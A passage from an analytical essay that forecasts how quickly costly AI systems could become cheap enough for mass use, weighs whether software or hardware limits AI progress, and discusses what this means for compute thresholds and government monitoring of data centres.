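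AI can also do research that improves chips and software, which creates a feedback loop. In a simplified model by Davidson and colleagues, this loop produces explosive growth if AI takes over more than a fifth of chip research, even if it automates nothing else. The threshold is one fifth because *r* is 5. For software alone, AI would have to do at least three-quarters of the research if *r* is 1.3, and even full automation would not be enough if *r* is as low as Stockfish's. But the model leaves out the time it takes to build things, which matters most for chips because researchers still have to wait for the factory, however quickly they improve the designs.

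### From the first costly system to mass use

Suppose the first AI system that can do a skilled office worker's job costs $50,000 for a day's work, while the worker costs $500. If the system's cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the earlier formula for the wait gives

*T* = ln(*C* ÷ *P*) ÷ ln *f*

years, where *C* is the starting cost and *P* the worker's. The table uses four rates of decline. The lowest counts only cheaper chips. The next two are the ends of the most plausible range for AI in general, and the highest is the rate for the best scores on one science test.

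| Starting cost per day | 1.5-fold a year | 5-fold | 13-fold | 31-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5.8 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| $50,000 | 11.5 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| $500,000 | 17.3 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 2.0 years |

At the faster rates, a tenfold error in the starting cost changes the answer by about a year. Wrongly assuming that only chips will improve changes it by many years, and someone who used Cotra's old figure for algorithms would have come close to doing that. At the faster rates, a forecaster also needs to know who the customers are. A household that would pay $50 a day has to wait as long as a firm that would pay $500 a day for a system that starts out ten times as expensive.

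Mass use also requires enough chips. If renting the equivalent of an H100 costs $2 an hour and the system's price covers only the chips, $50,000 pays for 25,000 hours, or about 1,040 chips running for 24 hours to do one worker's job. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. On the first day, it could do the work of about 1,400 people.

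Suppose AI companies can initially devote 10 million H100-equivalents to these jobs. Suppose also that mass use means the system does the work of 100 million people. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the total capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year. The compute needed for each job falls too, but more slowly than the price of doing the job, because part of the price drop comes from cheaper chips.

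| | Cost falls 5-fold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price matches the worker's | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Enough chips for 100 million workers | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Same, if capacity grows 4-fold a year from the third year | 4.0 years | 2.9 years |
| Same, if capacity never grows | 7.6 years | 4.3 years |

The third row allows for the effect of the demonstration on construction. Gigawatt data centres that companies order after the demonstration add no capacity for about two years. Even if they then raise capacity growth from 2.3-fold to fourfold a year, they shorten the wait by only about two to six months. Chips that engineers start designing after the demonstration arrive even later. Work on software can shorten the wait most, and it can begin the same week. If extra research raises the yearly fall in cost from 5-fold to 13-fold, the system reaches 100 million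 jobs more than a year sooner.

Starting with 1 million chips instead of 10 million would add about a year, and aiming for 10 million workers instead of 100 million would save about a year. While chips are in short supply, the price may also stay above $500 after the cost has fallen to that level.

The calculation leaves out the time firms take to reorganise. It also assumes that the system can do the whole job, and that there is a clear date when this first becomes possible. In practice, AI will probably do parts of the job cheaply before any system can do all of it, so some of the data centres and customers will already exist by then.

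### Does software or hardware set the pace?

All these waits depend on better software, so it matters whether software can keep improving without much more hardware. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in what models can do had come from algorithmic progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records.

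At the speed Meta got from its H100s when it trained Llama 3.1, 10²⁶ operations take about 83 million chip-hours. That would cost about $170 million at $2 per chip-hour, and Colossus 2 could in principle do the same work in little more than two days. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the claim covers most models but not all, so Anthropic's largest models may have needed more operations.

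IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. If the estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in algorithms relied on inflated figures for Claude's compute, the true gain was larger.

Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further with reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital notes that the companies measure loss on different text, so the Sonnet comparison is more reliable. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but these gains did not require a better pretrained model.

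Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues the opposite, that compute is the key to AI progress, because the best algorithmic advances are ways to use more compute and researchers may need large amounts of it to find them. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, but allows that AI could improve faster than predicted if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.

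*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a similar view. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take twice as long to double. The model assumes that software alone can't produce a self-sustaining acceleration, so its results can't show that such an acceleration is impossible.

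Anthropic's recent progress is a partial test. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no clear bottleneck ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgements.

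Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If their work and the computers matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each, so researchers with a fixed supply of computers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raised this to about ten times because the easy ideas would run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

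The supply of computers was probably not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli assumes that software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace with the same computers. If the company increases computing in step with labour, each only needs to double. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, whereas METR estimated 80%.

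Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit for progress. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers faster, one can credit the resulting progress to AI or to the computers. A forecaster who assumes that the company can keep buying computers needs to know only the total progress. But if chips run short, Tadepalli's way of assigning credit gives the better forecast, because AI that makes researchers faster will then help less.

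Kaplan's figures are compatible with the view that hardware limits experiments, because software can account for most of the recent gains while hardware limits how quickly researchers find the next ones. A $170 million training run is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but the company can clearly afford to spend far more on research than it spends on final training runs. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

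The same distinction determines whether software progress could keep accelerating without new chips. Suppose AI does all the researchers' work and software has an *r* of 1.3. If the number of experiments is fixed, only the labour part of Tadepalli's formula grows with better software. The effective return is then 0.55 × 1.3, or about 0.7, which is below 1, so progress would slow down. But Davidson and colleagues note that doubling the efficiency of algorithms also doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run. If that holds fully, the return is 1.3 again and progress accelerates.

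It won't hold fully for methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such methods make acceleration harder to sustain but thinks the effect is small. They inflate estimates of algorithmic progress only when training runs grow a lot between measurements, and Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. He asks the companies to publish data that would settle this. Without that data, estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

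### Counting on high cost for time

The companies that build a costly AI system can afford to use it from the start, even if few others can, so its cost may not give governments several years to prepare. At $50,000 a day each, ten artificial researchers working all year would cost about $180 million, and 500 would cost about $9 billion, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's current yearly spending on computing. If they are good at research, the system could affect AI progress years before it does much ordinary office work. Their work would also help bring the cost down, so the waits in the tables are too long.

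High training costs don't keep rivals out for long either. Suppose the first system costs $1 billion to train. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, a rival could match it two years later for about $28 million, even if chips got no cheaper. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to catch up with a given model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, the rival would need about $300,000 to $4 million.

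A commenter on the post objected that the result depended on a few models, such as the largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the commenter expected the rate to be close to earlier estimates. That is a good reason not to treat 60-fold as the general pace of algorithmic progress. It is less reassuring to someone who relies on cost as a barrier, because the first system to reach a new ability may well be inefficient.

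Rules that apply only to very large training runs have the same weakness. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold keeps models of a given ability covered for only about 15 months longer. backslashN raised a related worry about proposals to publish algorithms openly while inspectors monitor large computing clusters. If a dangerous system needs less compute than expected, someone could train it on a cluster too small to be monitored.

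If hardware limits research, governments have more ways to monitor and slow AI development. They can see a gigawatt data centre under construction about two years before it opens, and they can restrict the computing that companies use for experiments, the kind of rule that Tadepalli's analysis supports. Such limits would slow the discovery of cheaper methods as well as more capable ones. Freezing the total number of chips without slowing software would be less effective. In the earlier example, the costly system could still do the work of 100 million people after four to eight years.
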